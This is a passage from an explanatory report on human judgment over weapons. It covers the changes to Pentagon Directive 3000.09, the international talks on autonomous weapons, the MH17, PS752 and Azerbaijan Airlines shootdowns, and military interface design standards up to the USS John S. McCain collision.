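The Department of Defense kept the structure of the directive and changed many of its details:

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other operating conditions |
| Controls | Understandable to trained operators | Must also show which actions are the operator's and which are the system's |
| Exempt defensive weapons | Defend crewed platforms, or bases with people in them | May sit elsewhere on a network, and may also defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
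| Loss of communications | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms must not select new targets | No separate rule |
| Target groups | No definition | A particular formation of tanks counts; a model of tank does not |
| Artificial intelligence | No specific rules | Ethical principles, tests of robustness, and quick reprogramming to correct unwanted behaviour |

The new rule on controls addresses confusion about which mode a system is in, the error that led to the loss of the F/A-18 over Iraq. A Patriot display that met the rule would have warned the crew that readying a launcher would also release a missile.

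The wider exemption is harder to justify. In 2012 the reason for exempting a weapon that fires by itself from senior review was that it protected people's lives. The 2023 version extends the exemption to weapons that protect uncrewed boats and vehicles, where waiting for a person's approval might mean losing only equipment. An operator must still be able to stop the weapon, and it may fire only at equipment, but that includes aircraft and boats with people aboard.

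The removal of the rule on lost communications probably matters less than it seems. A drone that its designers intend to pick new targets after losing its link is an autonomous weapon by definition and needs review. But the old rule was easier to test, because an engineer could cut the link and see what the drone did, while the new one depends on what the designers intended.

The 2023 version also created a working group to advise on which weapons need review. The directive still did not define "appropriate levels". Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official responsible for the update, told NOTUS that the drafters had wanted a document that could adapt to new technology.

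### A tank formation that scatters

An article in Just Security uses a hypothetical attack to examine whether the directive allows drones to search for targets that have moved. Reconnaissance aircraft find a formation of enemy tanks, and a brigade launches a group of drones at it. When the drones arrive 20 minutes later, the tanks have scattered to seek cover.

At launch, the drones count as semi-autonomous under the directive because an operator chose a particular formation, which qualifies as a specific target group. They therefore need no senior review.

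Twenty minutes later, it is much less clear which tanks the operator chose. A tank driving across country at 30 kilometres an hour can be 10 kilometres away by then, so the original tanks could be anywhere within more than 300 square kilometres. If there were ten of them and the same area now contains ten others, a drone that recognises tanks perfectly but cannot tell one from another has only an even chance of attacking one that the operator selected. The others might be enemy tanks, friendly tanks, or captured tanks with friendly crews.

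If the reconnaissance aircraft had followed each tank from the start and passed its position to the drones, a person would still have selected every tank as a target. If the drones instead searched the area for anything that looked like a tank, they would be attacking a type of target. The directive does not accept a type as a specific target group, so the weapon would be autonomous. The defence exemption would not cover it, so the brigade could use it this way only if the senior officials had approved it.

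A commander could seek that approval before the battle and, at launch, authorise attacks on any tank within a certain area for the next 15 minutes. Without that approval, the drones must follow the rule on time and area. An operator can then select new targets from the drones' pictures if the link works, but the drones must break off if the enemy is jamming it.

Armies dislike that result because a competent enemy will jam and scatter. Ukrainian intelligence says that in February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, a drone that can find and attack targets without a link to an operator.

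The directive thus gives a usable answer if the commander decides beforehand what kind of attack this is, but it does not settle how far a formation can spread before it stops being that formation. Just Security wants the Pentagon to define that limit, partly because it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible if the drones then attacked unlawfully. The operators also need to know the limit, because if they expect their drones to break off and the drones keep searching, they have made the same kind of mistake about the system's mode as the Patriot officer.

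### Too vague, or flexible enough?

Critics say that "appropriate levels of human judgment" is so vague that no weapon could fail the test. The directive doesn't specify how much time or information a person must have to make a decision, or what error rate is acceptable. Had the standard applied before 2003, the Army could have called the judgment of its Patriot crews appropriate, and no one could have used its wording to prove the Army wrong. The officials who apply the standard work for the department that wants the weapon. A 2024 law requires them to report approvals to Congress, but the public cannot see what they accepted as appropriate or why.

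US officials reply that the vagueness is deliberate. In 2016 the US mission to the United Nations said that the right level of judgment changes with the weapon's operating environment. Just Security lists other factors, such as the weapon's function, the time available and the ways it might fail. A rule strict enough for a drone that hunts tanks would make a last-moment defence such as Phalanx useless.

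A US paper for the 2018 Geneva arms talks argued more convincingly that an operator who presses a button by reflex whenever the machine recommends a strike has complete control over the weapon but exercises almost no judgment. The loss of the Tornado supports this, since the Patriot crew would probably have satisfied a rule requiring a person to approve each launch, but not one requiring judgment.

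The defenders are right that no single level of human judgment suits every weapon, but the Pentagon could set a level for each one. This would address the complaint that nobody outside the Pentagon can tell whether a particular weapon has met the standard. For Phalanx, the Pentagon might specify who must confirm that the line of fire is clear before the gun goes to automatic, and for Patriot, what outside information a crew needs before firing at a lone track. Some of these requirements would have to stay secret because an enemy could exploit them, but Congress and the Pentagon's own testers could still check them.

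### British, NATO and Australian formulas

America's allies have written their own standards, and most are no more precise. Britain's policy on military AI, published in June 2022, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A person may supervise the weapon as it operates or set its operating limits beforehand. That covers both a drone operator and an officer who writes an Aegis doctrine statement. Britain also says it does not intend to develop fully autonomous weapons. A House of Lords committee pointed out in 2023 that the government had no working definition of an autonomous weapon, and the government declined to adopt one.

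NATO's 2021 principles, which cover military AI in general, require "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. The wording closely follows the Pentagon's 2020 AI principles, which the 2023 directive incorporates, so NATO's version has the same gap.

In a 2019 paper for the Geneva talks, Australia instead described a "system of control" in which people make decisions at many stages: design, legal review, testing, training, orders for the operation, limits on the weapon's use, and a review afterwards. This fits the accident record better than a formula about the last moment before firing. The Tornado's crew died partly because of decisions that other people had made years earlier about classification criteria and training. But responsibility can be spread across so many people that each assumes someone at another stage has dealt with a problem. The paper is also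 more a description of how Australia's forces already work than a standard they could fail to meet.

None of these policies binds an ally's crew. In 2003, the RAF airmen's safety depended on American rules for an American missile battery, and a British policy on human involvement would not have applied to it.

### Washington in 2026

In a January 2026 memorandum, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth urged the armed forces to become "AI-first". He also called for contracts that let the military put suppliers' AI models to "any lawful use", with no further limits set by the supplier. Lawful use can include autonomous weapons, because US policy permits them with approval.

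This led to a dispute in February with Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, which the military was already using. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, which it argued current AI models were not reliable enough to run. The Pentagon held that the law and the government, not a private company, should decide how the military uses a tool. At the end of the month Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic challenged the decision in court.

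Anthropic's condition was stricter than Directive 3000.09, which bans no class of autonomous weapon. If Anthropic was right about reliability, though, the directive should in principle lead to the same result, because a weapon that runs on an unreliable model ought to fail the tests that senior reviewers require. The dispute was partly about whether a supplier should have to trust that process. The Pentagon reasonably objected to a patchwork of private rules, since a commander needs to know before a battle what the software will and won't do. But a supplier may know about weaknesses in a model that military testers have not found.

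On 5 June Trump signed a national security memorandum to "responsibly accelerate the use of AI across intelligence and warfighting domains" (quoted in Just Security). Weaver (2026), in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, reported that it ordered the armed forces and security agencies to adopt AI faster. The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to review and update Directive 3000.09.

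Reactions did not divide neatly by party. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, feared that the Pentagon would change the policy without thinking through the consequences, and wrote to Hegseth to ask what changes it was considering. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that any policy on AI could be out of date within six months. Horowitz was less worried about the rewrite because he trusted the armed forces to want reliable weapons, but he thought it would be useful for Congress to write the human role in decisions about force into law.

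No new directive appears to have become public by early December, three months after the deadline. The Pentagon may have finished one without releasing it. A 2023 law requires it to tell the congressional defence committees about any change within 30 days, so they may know more than the public.

#### The Senate committee's framework

The Senate Armed Services Committee had meanwhile written its own rules into the annual defence bill, which it finished drafting on 10 June. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a framework in which the committee kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and tried to specify what it requires. Human operators must be able to supervise a system and intervene or end an engagement. The system must have a fail-safe way to return to manual control, give its controllers adequate data,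 and keep records of the data and logic it used to select targets. The bill would also turn the directive's senior review into law and create a repository for reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

Gaps in the Vincennes's tapes left the cause of the altitude error unresolved, and fuller records might have settled it. A repository would have brought Patriot's near misses of 1991 to the attention of the people who planned its use in 2003, if the units had reported them.

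The rule on supervision could be the biggest change, depending on how strictly the Pentagon reads it. Under the directive, officials may approve a weapon that nobody can recall after launch. If the Senate text means that an operator must be able to stop a weapon at any moment, it rules out drones that keep searching for targets when the enemy jams their link. If a timer or a pre-set boundary counts as a way to end an engagement, the rule changes much less. The committee probably did not intend a ban, since it also urges the Pentagon in the same text to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

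NOTUS notes that the bill does not explain what human judgment would involve, so the original complaint about the directive still applies. Enforcement is another weakness, because the framework relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office and the administration's budget request for the year proposed cutting that office's funds by two-thirds. The office had found Patriot training inadequate in 2013.

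The committee was more definite about nuclear weapons. It would forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate one, but it did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting as well.

The committee's Republican majority and its senior Democrat, Jack Reed, supported the framework, which largely follows a bill that Reed and Senator Chris Coons had introduced two days earlier. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreements between Congress and the Pentagon, which may help explain why senators wanted to put Pentagon policy into law. In late October, the Center for American Progress was still urging lawmakers to include strong safeguards in the bill, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

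It is unclear whether the framework survived. The House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December, refers to a joint explanatory statement, which usually accompanies a compromise between the two chambers. Its first two titles, on procurement and research, include narrower measures, such as autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels and standards for networked, autonomous defences against small drones, but no section on human judgment over weapons in general. Congress often places such broad rules in later titles, so their absence from the first two is weak evidence that negotiators removed them.

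The committee had also recommended a new command for robotic and autonomous systems, whose duties would include joint training and doctrine. Hegseth proposed his own Autonomous Warfare Command in the autumn. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on 2 December that its planners had received deadlines. Neither version of the directive solves the problem of each service certifying its own operators, but a single command responsible for training could help.

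#### Software outside the directive

All versions of the directive regulate weapons. The 2023 text leaves out autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", so a program that only suggests targets to a staff officer may fall outside it, even if the officer approves nearly all of them. Just Security gives the example of "agentic warfare", Scale AI's term for AI programs that plan and carry out several steps of an operation and propose courses of action to a commander. It is unclear where such programs fit in the Pentagon's categories. The gap became harder to ignore in 2026, when US forces used AI to help identify targets in the war with Iran and mistakenly struck a girls' school in Minab.

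### The talks on "meaningful human control"

International talks began soon after the Pentagon's first directive. In 2013 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers, told their chairperson to convene experts on autonomous weapons. They set up a formal expert group in 2016. In the same period the British campaign group Article 36 popularised the phrase "meaningful human control", which many governments took up.

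Supporters of "meaningful human control" generally mean that a person must understand the weapon and the situation well enough to foresee what will happen, and must be able to step in, not just press a button. Bode and Watts use the air defence accidents as evidence that human control can exist in name only. The United States prefers "judgment", which it says may consist of decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon and need not involve direct control of it. The two terms are about equally vague, but "control" suggests that a person can still affect what the weapon does after launch, while "judgment" may end at launch.

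The International Committee of the Red Cross proposed more specific rules in 2021. The rules would ban autonomous weapons with unpredictable effects and those that target people. All others would need effective human supervision and limits on the type of target, the area, the duration and the situation of use. These limits resemble the Pentagon's conditions for exempting ship and base defences from senior review, and Phalanx could probably meet them. The main disagreement is therefore about attack weapons, such as the drones in the tank example, and about whether the limits should be legally binding.

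António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, set 2026 as the deadline for a binding agreement. In September the expert group adopted a report that Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, calls heavily watered down. The convention's members met in Geneva in November for a review conference, which Travers (2026), in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’*, had said could be another missed opportunity.

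Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference launch negotiations. Løvold reports that a clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and that a dozen states supported a deadline of one year. But the convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block a decision. The text became weaker as the week went on:

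| When | What the draft proposed |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; new rules only "where necessary" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 02:00 | Negotiate an instrument, including "prohibitions and restrictions", without settling whether it would be binding |
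| Saturday, by 03:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

The members accepted the last version, with 2028 as the target date. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that others might view it less favorably, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Campaigners called it a further delay of two years.

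Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blames American and Russian opposition, as Løvold does. Løvold's publisher, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty. His account of the last night attributes more of the obstruction to Russia than to the United States. Russian diplomats reportedly said they had no instructions to agree to any negotiations, and then objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". He says the United States helped weaken the text earlier, but does not say that it blocked a particular word. ABC News also attributes the obstruction largely to Russia, while noting that the United States too wants fewer limits on developing such weapons.

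Løvold concludes that governments that want binding rules will have to pursue them outside the convention. They could agree on a stricter text there because no opponent could veto it, but the countries with the most advanced autonomous weapons would probably stay out. Governments took this route with anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, and neither the United States nor Russia has joined either treaty.

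## Airliners shot down by ground-based missile crews, 2014 to 2024

A missile crew in eastern Ukraine shot down a Malaysian airliner in July 2014, two months after governments held their first expert meeting on autonomous weapons in Geneva. Over the next ten years, air defences in Iran and Russia hit two more airliners. Two of the weapons, and reportedly the third, were Russian-designed vehicles that carry both radar and missiles. Such a vehicle can operate alone, but it normally works under a command post with a wider view of the airspace.

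### Malaysia Airlines Flight 17

On 17 July 2014 a missile from a Buk launcher hit Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 at 33,000 feet on its way from Amsterdam to Kuala Lumpur, killing all 298 people aboard. The Dutch Safety Board identified the type of missile in 2015. Criminal investigators from five countries traced the launcher to a Russian army brigade, and in 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men in their absence of murder for helping to deploy it on land held by pro-Russian separatists.

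A full Buk battery has a search radar on one vehicle, a command post on another and several launch vehicles. Each launch vehicle has its own radar, which covers only a sector of the sky and mainly guides missiles. The investigators found evidence of a single launch vehicle, travelling without the rest of its battery, and no evidence that its crew had civil flight data.

Nobody has published how long the crew tracked the airliner. At about 900 kilometres an hour, it would have taken two minutes to fly the last 30 kilometres towards them. It was flying level and posed them no obvious danger, so they could have let it go. But separatist forces had shot down several Ukrainian military aircraft that summer, including a transport plane three days earlier, and the court thought the crew had probably meant to hit another military aircraft. Most of the traffic overhead was civil. Ukraine had closed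 the airspace only below 32,000 feet, and about 160 airliners crossed the area that day before it closed the rest. The Dutch Safety Board concluded that Ukraine already had sufficient reason to close all of it.

The crew's names, their orders and what their screen showed are still not public. Russia denies any involvement, and the missile's manufacturer argued that it was launched from a different place. In May 2025 the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, found that Russia had breached its duties under the convention on civil aviation.

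### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752

In the early hours of 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed US troops. It expected the Americans to strike back, so it put its air defences on their highest alert and placed mobile launchers around Tehran. At 06:12 local time, Flight 752, a Boeing 737, took off from the city's international airport. Less than three minutes later a missile from a Tor, a short-range launcher operated by Iran's Revolutionary Guards, exploded beside it. All 176 people aboard died.

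Iran gave its account in its Civil Aviation Organization's *PS752 Accident Investigation* (2020) and in a final report in March 2021. Canada, which lost 55 citizens, appointed a forensic team with access to classified intelligence. *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (Government of Canada, 2021) sets out the team's findings. Only Iran has had access to the launcher, its recordings and its crew, so the Canadian team could often judge whether Iran's details were plausible but not whether they were true.

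#### How a departing airliner became an incoming missile

A Tor has one radar to find targets and another to track them. Both measure a target's direction relative to the vehicle, so the system needs the vehicle's heading to convert that direction into a compass bearing. Iran says the crew moved the launcher about 100 metres at 04:54 and then made a mistake aligning it with north. From then on, the system added 107 degrees to every bearing, or 105 degrees according to the final report.

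| | True value | What the operator saw |
|---|---|---|
| Direction from launcher to aircraft | 143° (south-east, towards the airport) | 250° (west-south-west, towards Iraq) |
| Aircraft's course | 309° (north-west) | 56° (north-east, towards Tehran) |
| Distance, speed and height | Correct | Correct |

Binnie (2020) noted that the text of Iran's 2020 report gives the false course as 52 degrees, while its map gives 56. The map is probably right, since adding the radar's 107-degree misalignment to the aircraft's true course of 309 degrees gives 416, or 56 after subtracting 360.

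The airliner was flying towards the launcher, 14 degrees off a direct line, but the heading error made it seem to have come from a different direction. A target approaching from the airport would probably have been an airliner, but one approaching from the direction of Iraq could be an American cruise missile. Brigadier General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Guards' aerospace force, said the air defence network had reported incoming cruise missiles several times that night. No American missile came, and 30 airliners had landed at or left the airport that morning.

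The operator could still have noticed that the aircraft was climbing, whereas cruise missiles usually fly low and level. Missile experts told the Government of Canada team that the heading error would not have affected the readings of speed or vertical movement. But screens of this kind usually show an unidentified object as a plain symbol, and the team could not find out how precisely this one showed height. The team's report is also inconsistent about how well a Tor can distinguish a large airliner from a cruise missile. It states in one place that a Tor in good condition should let its operator tell them apart, and in another that the system cannot easily do this by itself.

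#### The message and the launch

According to Iran's final report, the operator detected the aircraft at 06:13:56, tried to report it to his coordination centre at 06:14:19 and fired at 06:14:39. He therefore had 43 seconds, and spent the last 20 waiting for an answer. Hajizadeh had said the operator had ten seconds to decide. The missile exploded 17 seconds after launch, and until then the operator could probably have diverted it by cutting off its radar guidance. He saw that the target was still flying and fired again, 30 seconds after the first shot.

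The coordination centre's recordings contain no message from the operator. Hajizadeh suggested that the network was overloaded or jammed, but Tehran's military prosecutor found no solid evidence of jamming. The Canadian team considered an overload more likely than jamming. It also pointed out that a network failure should have affected other launchers, and Iran has not reported any such effect. The team could not confirm that the operator ever tried to send the message.

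Iran's procedure prohibited operators from firing if they could not reach the coordination centre or received no order to fire, but nothing in the launcher enforced this rule. A lock like Patriot's Weapon Safe control could have required a signal from the centre before launch. Commanders would have had reason to object, because an enemy who cut the link would also have disabled the launcher.

The crew may have had other ways to check what the aircraft was. Some Tors carry a television camera, which might have shown the airliner's flashing lights in the dark. Some have IFF, but Russian sets may query on a different radio band from civil transponders. The Government of Canada team could not establish whether this launcher had a working camera or IFF. Some countries with older launchers mark civil air routes on the radar display by hand, which costs almost nothing, but this launcher's heading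 error would have put the routes in the wrong place relative to the aircraft.

Iran's military already had the best information about Flight 752. From about 04:00, the armed forces had to approve each departure from the airport so that air defence units would not mistake the plane for an enemy aircraft. They approved Flight 752 at about 05:55, about 19 minutes before one of their launchers fired at it. Their coordination office also received civil radar data. Iran has not disclosed whether anyone passed the approval or the radar data to the launcher crew.

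#### What Iran and Canada disagree about

Iran's investigators describe four successive errors: the misalignment, the failed message, the wrong identification and the launch without permission. They say the airliner would have survived if any one of these had not happened. The Canadian team accepted much of this account. It thought the misalignment likely, found no sign that anyone had planned the attack and had no information to contradict the claim that the operator fired without permission. It objected mainly that Iran blamed the operator and excluded his superiors' conduct from the inquiry.

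The most important factual dispute is whether the launcher was switched on. According to Iran's final report, it was on standby until 06:07. FlightGlobal noted that the airliner began its take-off roll about four minutes later, and that the investigators do not seem to have examined the effect of its delayed departure. By Iran's timings, if the flight had left ten minutes earlier, it would have passed while the launcher was still on standby.

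The Government of Canada team doubted that a launcher would sit idle for over an hour on a night of maximum alert, and concluded that it had probably been working since the move. In that time four other airliners left the airport, and all should have appeared to come from the south-west. If the operator had followed the procedure and asked about them, his superiors would have had four chances to notice that his bearings were wrong.

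Iran's version more easily explains why the crew did not fire at those four aircraft and why nobody found the error. Canada's fits the state of alert better, but for it to be true, commanders must have cleared four misplaced tracks without asking why they were misplaced. The launcher's recorders could settle the matter, but Iran has not released them. Iran has also not explained why moving the launcher 100 metres should upset its alignment. Launchers like this do not usually need realigning after a short drive, although they can lose their orientation if the crew switch off the power for a journey by trailer.

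Whichever version is right, a lack of basic training does not obviously explain the operator's actions. The Canadian team obtained unconfirmed information that he may have been a Tor instructor.

### Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243

On 25 December 2024 an Embraer 190 from Baku was trying to land in fog at Grozny, in southern Russia, while Russian air defences were fighting off Ukrainian drones. Explosions outside the aircraft damaged its controls. The pilots flew it across the Caspian Sea, but it crashed near Aktau in Kazakhstan, and 38 of the 67 people aboard died. Kazakhstan's preliminary report, in February 2025, described damage from objects outside the aircraft but did not identify them. In October 2025 President Vladimir Putin acknowledged that two Russian missiles had exploded about ten metres from the aircraft. He blamed the presence of a Ukrainian drone and technical faults in the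 air defence system.

Press reports identify the weapon as a Pantsir-S1, a truck with search and tracking radars, an optical sight, guns and missiles. The optical sight would have been of little use in fog. In July 2025 the Azerbaijani news outlet Minval published a statement it attributed to the crew's commander. According to the statement, he received the order to fire by telephone. Russia has not confirmed the document. It is not publicly known how long the crew had to decide or whether they had any civil flight data.

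These accounts point to different errors. If the missiles were meant for a drone, as Putin implied, the crew may never have misidentified the airliner. Their error would resemble the 1989 accident in which the El Paso's gun hit another ship behind its target. If the Minval document is genuine, a superior ordered an attack on a track that nobody had identified properly. A better display might help prevent the second error but not the first.

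### The lessons of 1988

Iran had particular reason to know these dangers because a US cruiser had shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. ICAO responded to that shootdown by writing guidance on military activity near civil aircraft.

| Precaution | Flight 17 | Flight 752 | Flight 8243 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A display that shows changes in height | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Civil flight data for the crew | No sign of any | The military had it; unclear whether the crew did | Unknown |
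| Closed airspace | Only below 32,000 feet | Only some routes near Iraq | Only after the aircraft was hit, according to Azerbaijan's president |
| A second person's approval before firing | Unknown | Required, but the operator fired without it | A superior's order by telephone, if the Minval document is genuine |

Closing the airspace is the only precaution that would have saved all three aircraft, whichever account of each launch is true, and it does not depend on a frightened crew's judgment. Iran's military rated the risk of misidentification as "very high" for flights crossing the Iraqi border but "low" for departures from Tehran. The Government of Canada team found little in Iran's reasoning to justify the difference, given that launchers on high alert were beside the airport's flight paths.

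Closing Iranian airspace before Iran's attack might have warned the Americans, but after the attack there was little left to hide. The US aviation authority barred American airlines from Iranian airspace at 03:40 but did not send the notice to Ukraine, and Iran did not warn airlines before Flight 752 left. Iran issued its first notice at 09:19, three hours after the airliner crashed, by which time flights from the same airport had already resumed.

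In July 2020, Iran's Civil Aviation Organization reported that military measures had reduced the chance of another shootdown like that of Flight 752 to "an improbable level", but it did not describe the measures. *What But Not Why*, a commentary on the final report by the law firm AHBL, reports that Iran also revised its procedures for issuing warnings to pilots and that the military told investigators it had taken adequate corrective action. Kathy Fox, who chaired Canada's Transportation Safety Board, did not believe the inquiry would make Iranian airspace safer, according to Abbotsford News' *Iran’s report on shootdown of Flight 752 doesn’t explain why it happened*. She had good grounds for doubt, since nobody outside Iran can check measures it has not described.

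Russia does not accept that it had a part in the loss of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, so it has announced no lessons from the shootdown. After the loss of Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243, Putin promised compensation and a legal assessment of officials' conduct, but Russia does not appear to have made public any change to its air defence crews' procedures.

### Has automation emptied the operator's role?

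Bode and Watts cite the Buk and Tor shootdowns, among other evidence, to argue that operators went from controlling weapons to supervising them as designers automated more of air defence. This left operators with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". In their view, human control has become "meaningless" in two senses. During an engagement, the system is too fast and the task too complex for the operator to deliberate. Over decades, each new function given to the machine has left the operator with less to decide.

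Bode and Watts also argue that armed forces, by using such weapons for years without much objection, have created an unspoken norm that a token human role is acceptable, which weakens the case for "meaningful human control" in treaty talks. They want international law to require that operators understand the system, including its known weaknesses, understand the situation around them, and can question the machine's decisions. They consider strict training necessary but not sufficient, and think current systems unintentionally make operators likely to fail.

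The operator who fired at Flight 752 did not know that his bearings were wrong, and he had no wider picture of the air traffic. The Buk crew had one radar and no command post, so it probably lacked a wider picture too.

Bode and Watts's explanation fits the Iranian shootdown less well. By Iran's account, the Tor detected and displayed an object, and its operator then decided that it was a threat, tried to report it and fired twice. He was not supervising an automatic engagement and had no machine decision to question. The main technical fault came from a badly performed manual procedure, which could have caused the same mistake in a weapon without automation. Iran's rules also required a superior's approval for every shot, so they don't show a norm of token control. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003, in which crews accepted the computer's classification, are much better evidence for the explanation.

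A fair reply is that automation produced the operator's picture of the world. He sat inside a vehicle looking at a symbol, with no view of the sky and perhaps no easy way to tell how large the object was. Speed also mattered, because someone with 43 seconds is less likely to question his instruments than someone with ten minutes. These points reasonably support the claim that his control was poor, but they do not show that decades of automation made it poor, and the remedy could be more automation or less.

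Better automation could probably have caught the first error in the Flight 752 shootdown. Airliners broadcast their position, and Iran's investigators say that ground stations were receiving Flight 752's signals normally until the missile exploded. A computer in the launcher could have compared the broadcast position with the radar's bearing, found a difference of 107 degrees and warned the crew. If the launcher had been on since 04:54, as the Canadians believe, the computer could have found the error earlier, using the flight that left at 05:00. A receiver could also have shown the Buk crew that the aircraft above them was an airliner, if someone had installed one and the crew had checked it.

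Better sensors would help too. Watts and Bode quote a sales manager for Crotale, a French launcher with a similar range to the Tor's, who was selling a thermal camera. He said, correctly, that radar shows an operator that something is there but not what it is.

None of this justifies automating the decision to fire. A Tor that classified targets automatically from a false bearing might have labelled Flight 752 a missile, as Patriot did with the Tornado. Armed forces are also reluctant to treat an airliner's broadcast as proof that an aircraft is civilian, because an attacker can imitate it. In Tehran, though, the military could have checked the signal against a departure it had approved 19 minutes earlier.

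## Interface standards and control stations, from the 2017 destroyer collision to drone fleets

Designers can build a launcher that warns its crew when its heading is wrong, which would have helped the Tor operator outside Tehran, but whether they do depends largely on what the buyer's contract requires. In the United States, these requirements come mainly from MIL-STD-1472, the Department of Defense's *Design Criteria Standard, Human Engineering*, which covers controls, displays, alarms and how software responds to users.

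### What binds a designer

The Pentagon issued revision D of its human engineering standard in March 1989, eight months after the Vincennes shootdown, and further revisions in 1996, 1999, 2012 and 2020. The latest, revision H, is 456 pages long, according to a bookseller's listing for the Department of Defense's *Human Engineering* (2020). In revision D, "shall" marked binding provisions, and "should" or "may" marked optional ones.

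One binding provision in the 2012 revision, directly relevant to the loss of the F/A-18 over Iraq, requires that users always have information on "operational modes and availability, either automatically or by request as needed". Allowing the information to be given "by request" weakens the rule, because a designer can comply by putting the mode on a page that the operator has to call up, and an operator who is sure of the mode has no reason to do so. Since 2023, Directive 3000.09 has gone further, calling for a display that distinguishes the operator's actions from the system's.

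Before dividing the work, developers must analyse which functions belong to hardware, software and people, according to the text on emilspec, a website of military specifications. They must also examine any division of work inherited from older equipment they reuse. Patriot is an example, since by Hawley's account its automatic mode used logic from a system for intercepting nuclear missiles.

The Army had tried to force this kind of analysis since the mid-1980s through a programme called MANPRINT, short for manpower and personnel integration. The Army counted the performance of the soldiers who would operate a weapon as part of the weapon's performance. Specialists assessed each new system for the number of soldiers it needed, their aptitude and training, the design of its controls, and its dangers to the crew, and reported before the Army decided whether to move to the next stage of development.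 MANPRINT did not prevent the Patriot shootdowns of 2003. The Army had already fielded Patriot when the programme began, and the specialists working on later versions mostly checked consoles.

The Pentagon now applies the same idea to all the services under the name human-systems integration, the part of procurement that fits equipment, crew numbers, skills and training to one another. A 2019 law made the defense secretary responsible for managing it across all acquisition programmes, as DeLuca notes in a Pentagon briefing. In April 2022 the Pentagon issued a separate instruction, DoDI 5000.95, which lists seven areas for programme managers to plan for and trade off against each other: human factors engineering, manpower, personnel, training, safety and occupational health, habitability, and protection of the crew. The instruction regulates how a programme does its work but sets no limit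 on how many mistakes a crew may make with the finished weapon.

Britain divides the task in a similar way. A Ministry of Defence publication, JSP 912, directs the ministry's own staff, and Defence Standard 00-251 sets out what suppliers must do when a contract includes it. British practice also covers the social and organisational setting in which people will use the equipment, which is not on the American list. In principle, this includes the habits of a unit that has learned never to question its machine.

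#### Checking and waiving

MIL-STD-1472 binds a company only if its contract cites the standard. In 1994 Defense Secretary William Perry told the services to prefer commercial and performance standards to detailed military ones, and the Pentagon cancelled many of its standards or turned them into guidance. By 2016 the House Armed Services Committee wanted the Pentagon to update its human-systems integration standards and write a standard practice for the field, according to DeLuca.

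Evaluators have long used checklists to assess designs against MIL-STD-1472. CSERIAC, a Pentagon information centre for ergonomics, published one that follows the main headings of revision D, with the evaluator recording how well the equipment complies with each. Such a list works well for finding an unreadable label or a switch that is too stiff, but poorly for judging whether a crew can supervise the whole system, because a console can pass under every heading and still leave its operators with a job they cannot do.

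The later process rules allow exceptions at several points. *SAE6906A*, the standard that contracts use for human-systems integration work, numbers each of its "shall" statements so that a programme can more easily adapt the list to its needs, which SAE International (2023) calls "tailoring". The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.88, Engineering* (2020) requires a programme's engineering plan to cover specialist subjects and design considerations, unless the approving official waives the requirement. It also calls for frequent usability checks with the people who will use the equipment. Some flexibility is sensible, since a radio battery does not need the same analysis as a missile system. But the officials who grant the exceptions also have to deliver the equipment on time, and testing with crews is slow.

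### The collision of USS John S. McCain

Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain was overtaking a tanker, the Alnic MC, in the Singapore Strait when it turned left into the tanker's path. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured. The destroyer carried Aegis, but the relevant machinery in this accident was its helm. *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC*, a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, outlines the events.

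The crew could control steering and thrust from several touchscreen stations. At about 05:19 the captain saw the helmsman struggling to steer and set the speed at the same time, so he ordered the crew to move speed control to the lee helm, the station beside the helmsman's. The crew member making the change also moved steering control there by mistake, according to Professional Mariner's *NTSB faults Navy oversight, training in fatal McCain collision*. The helmsman found that his wheel had no effect and reported a loss of steering.

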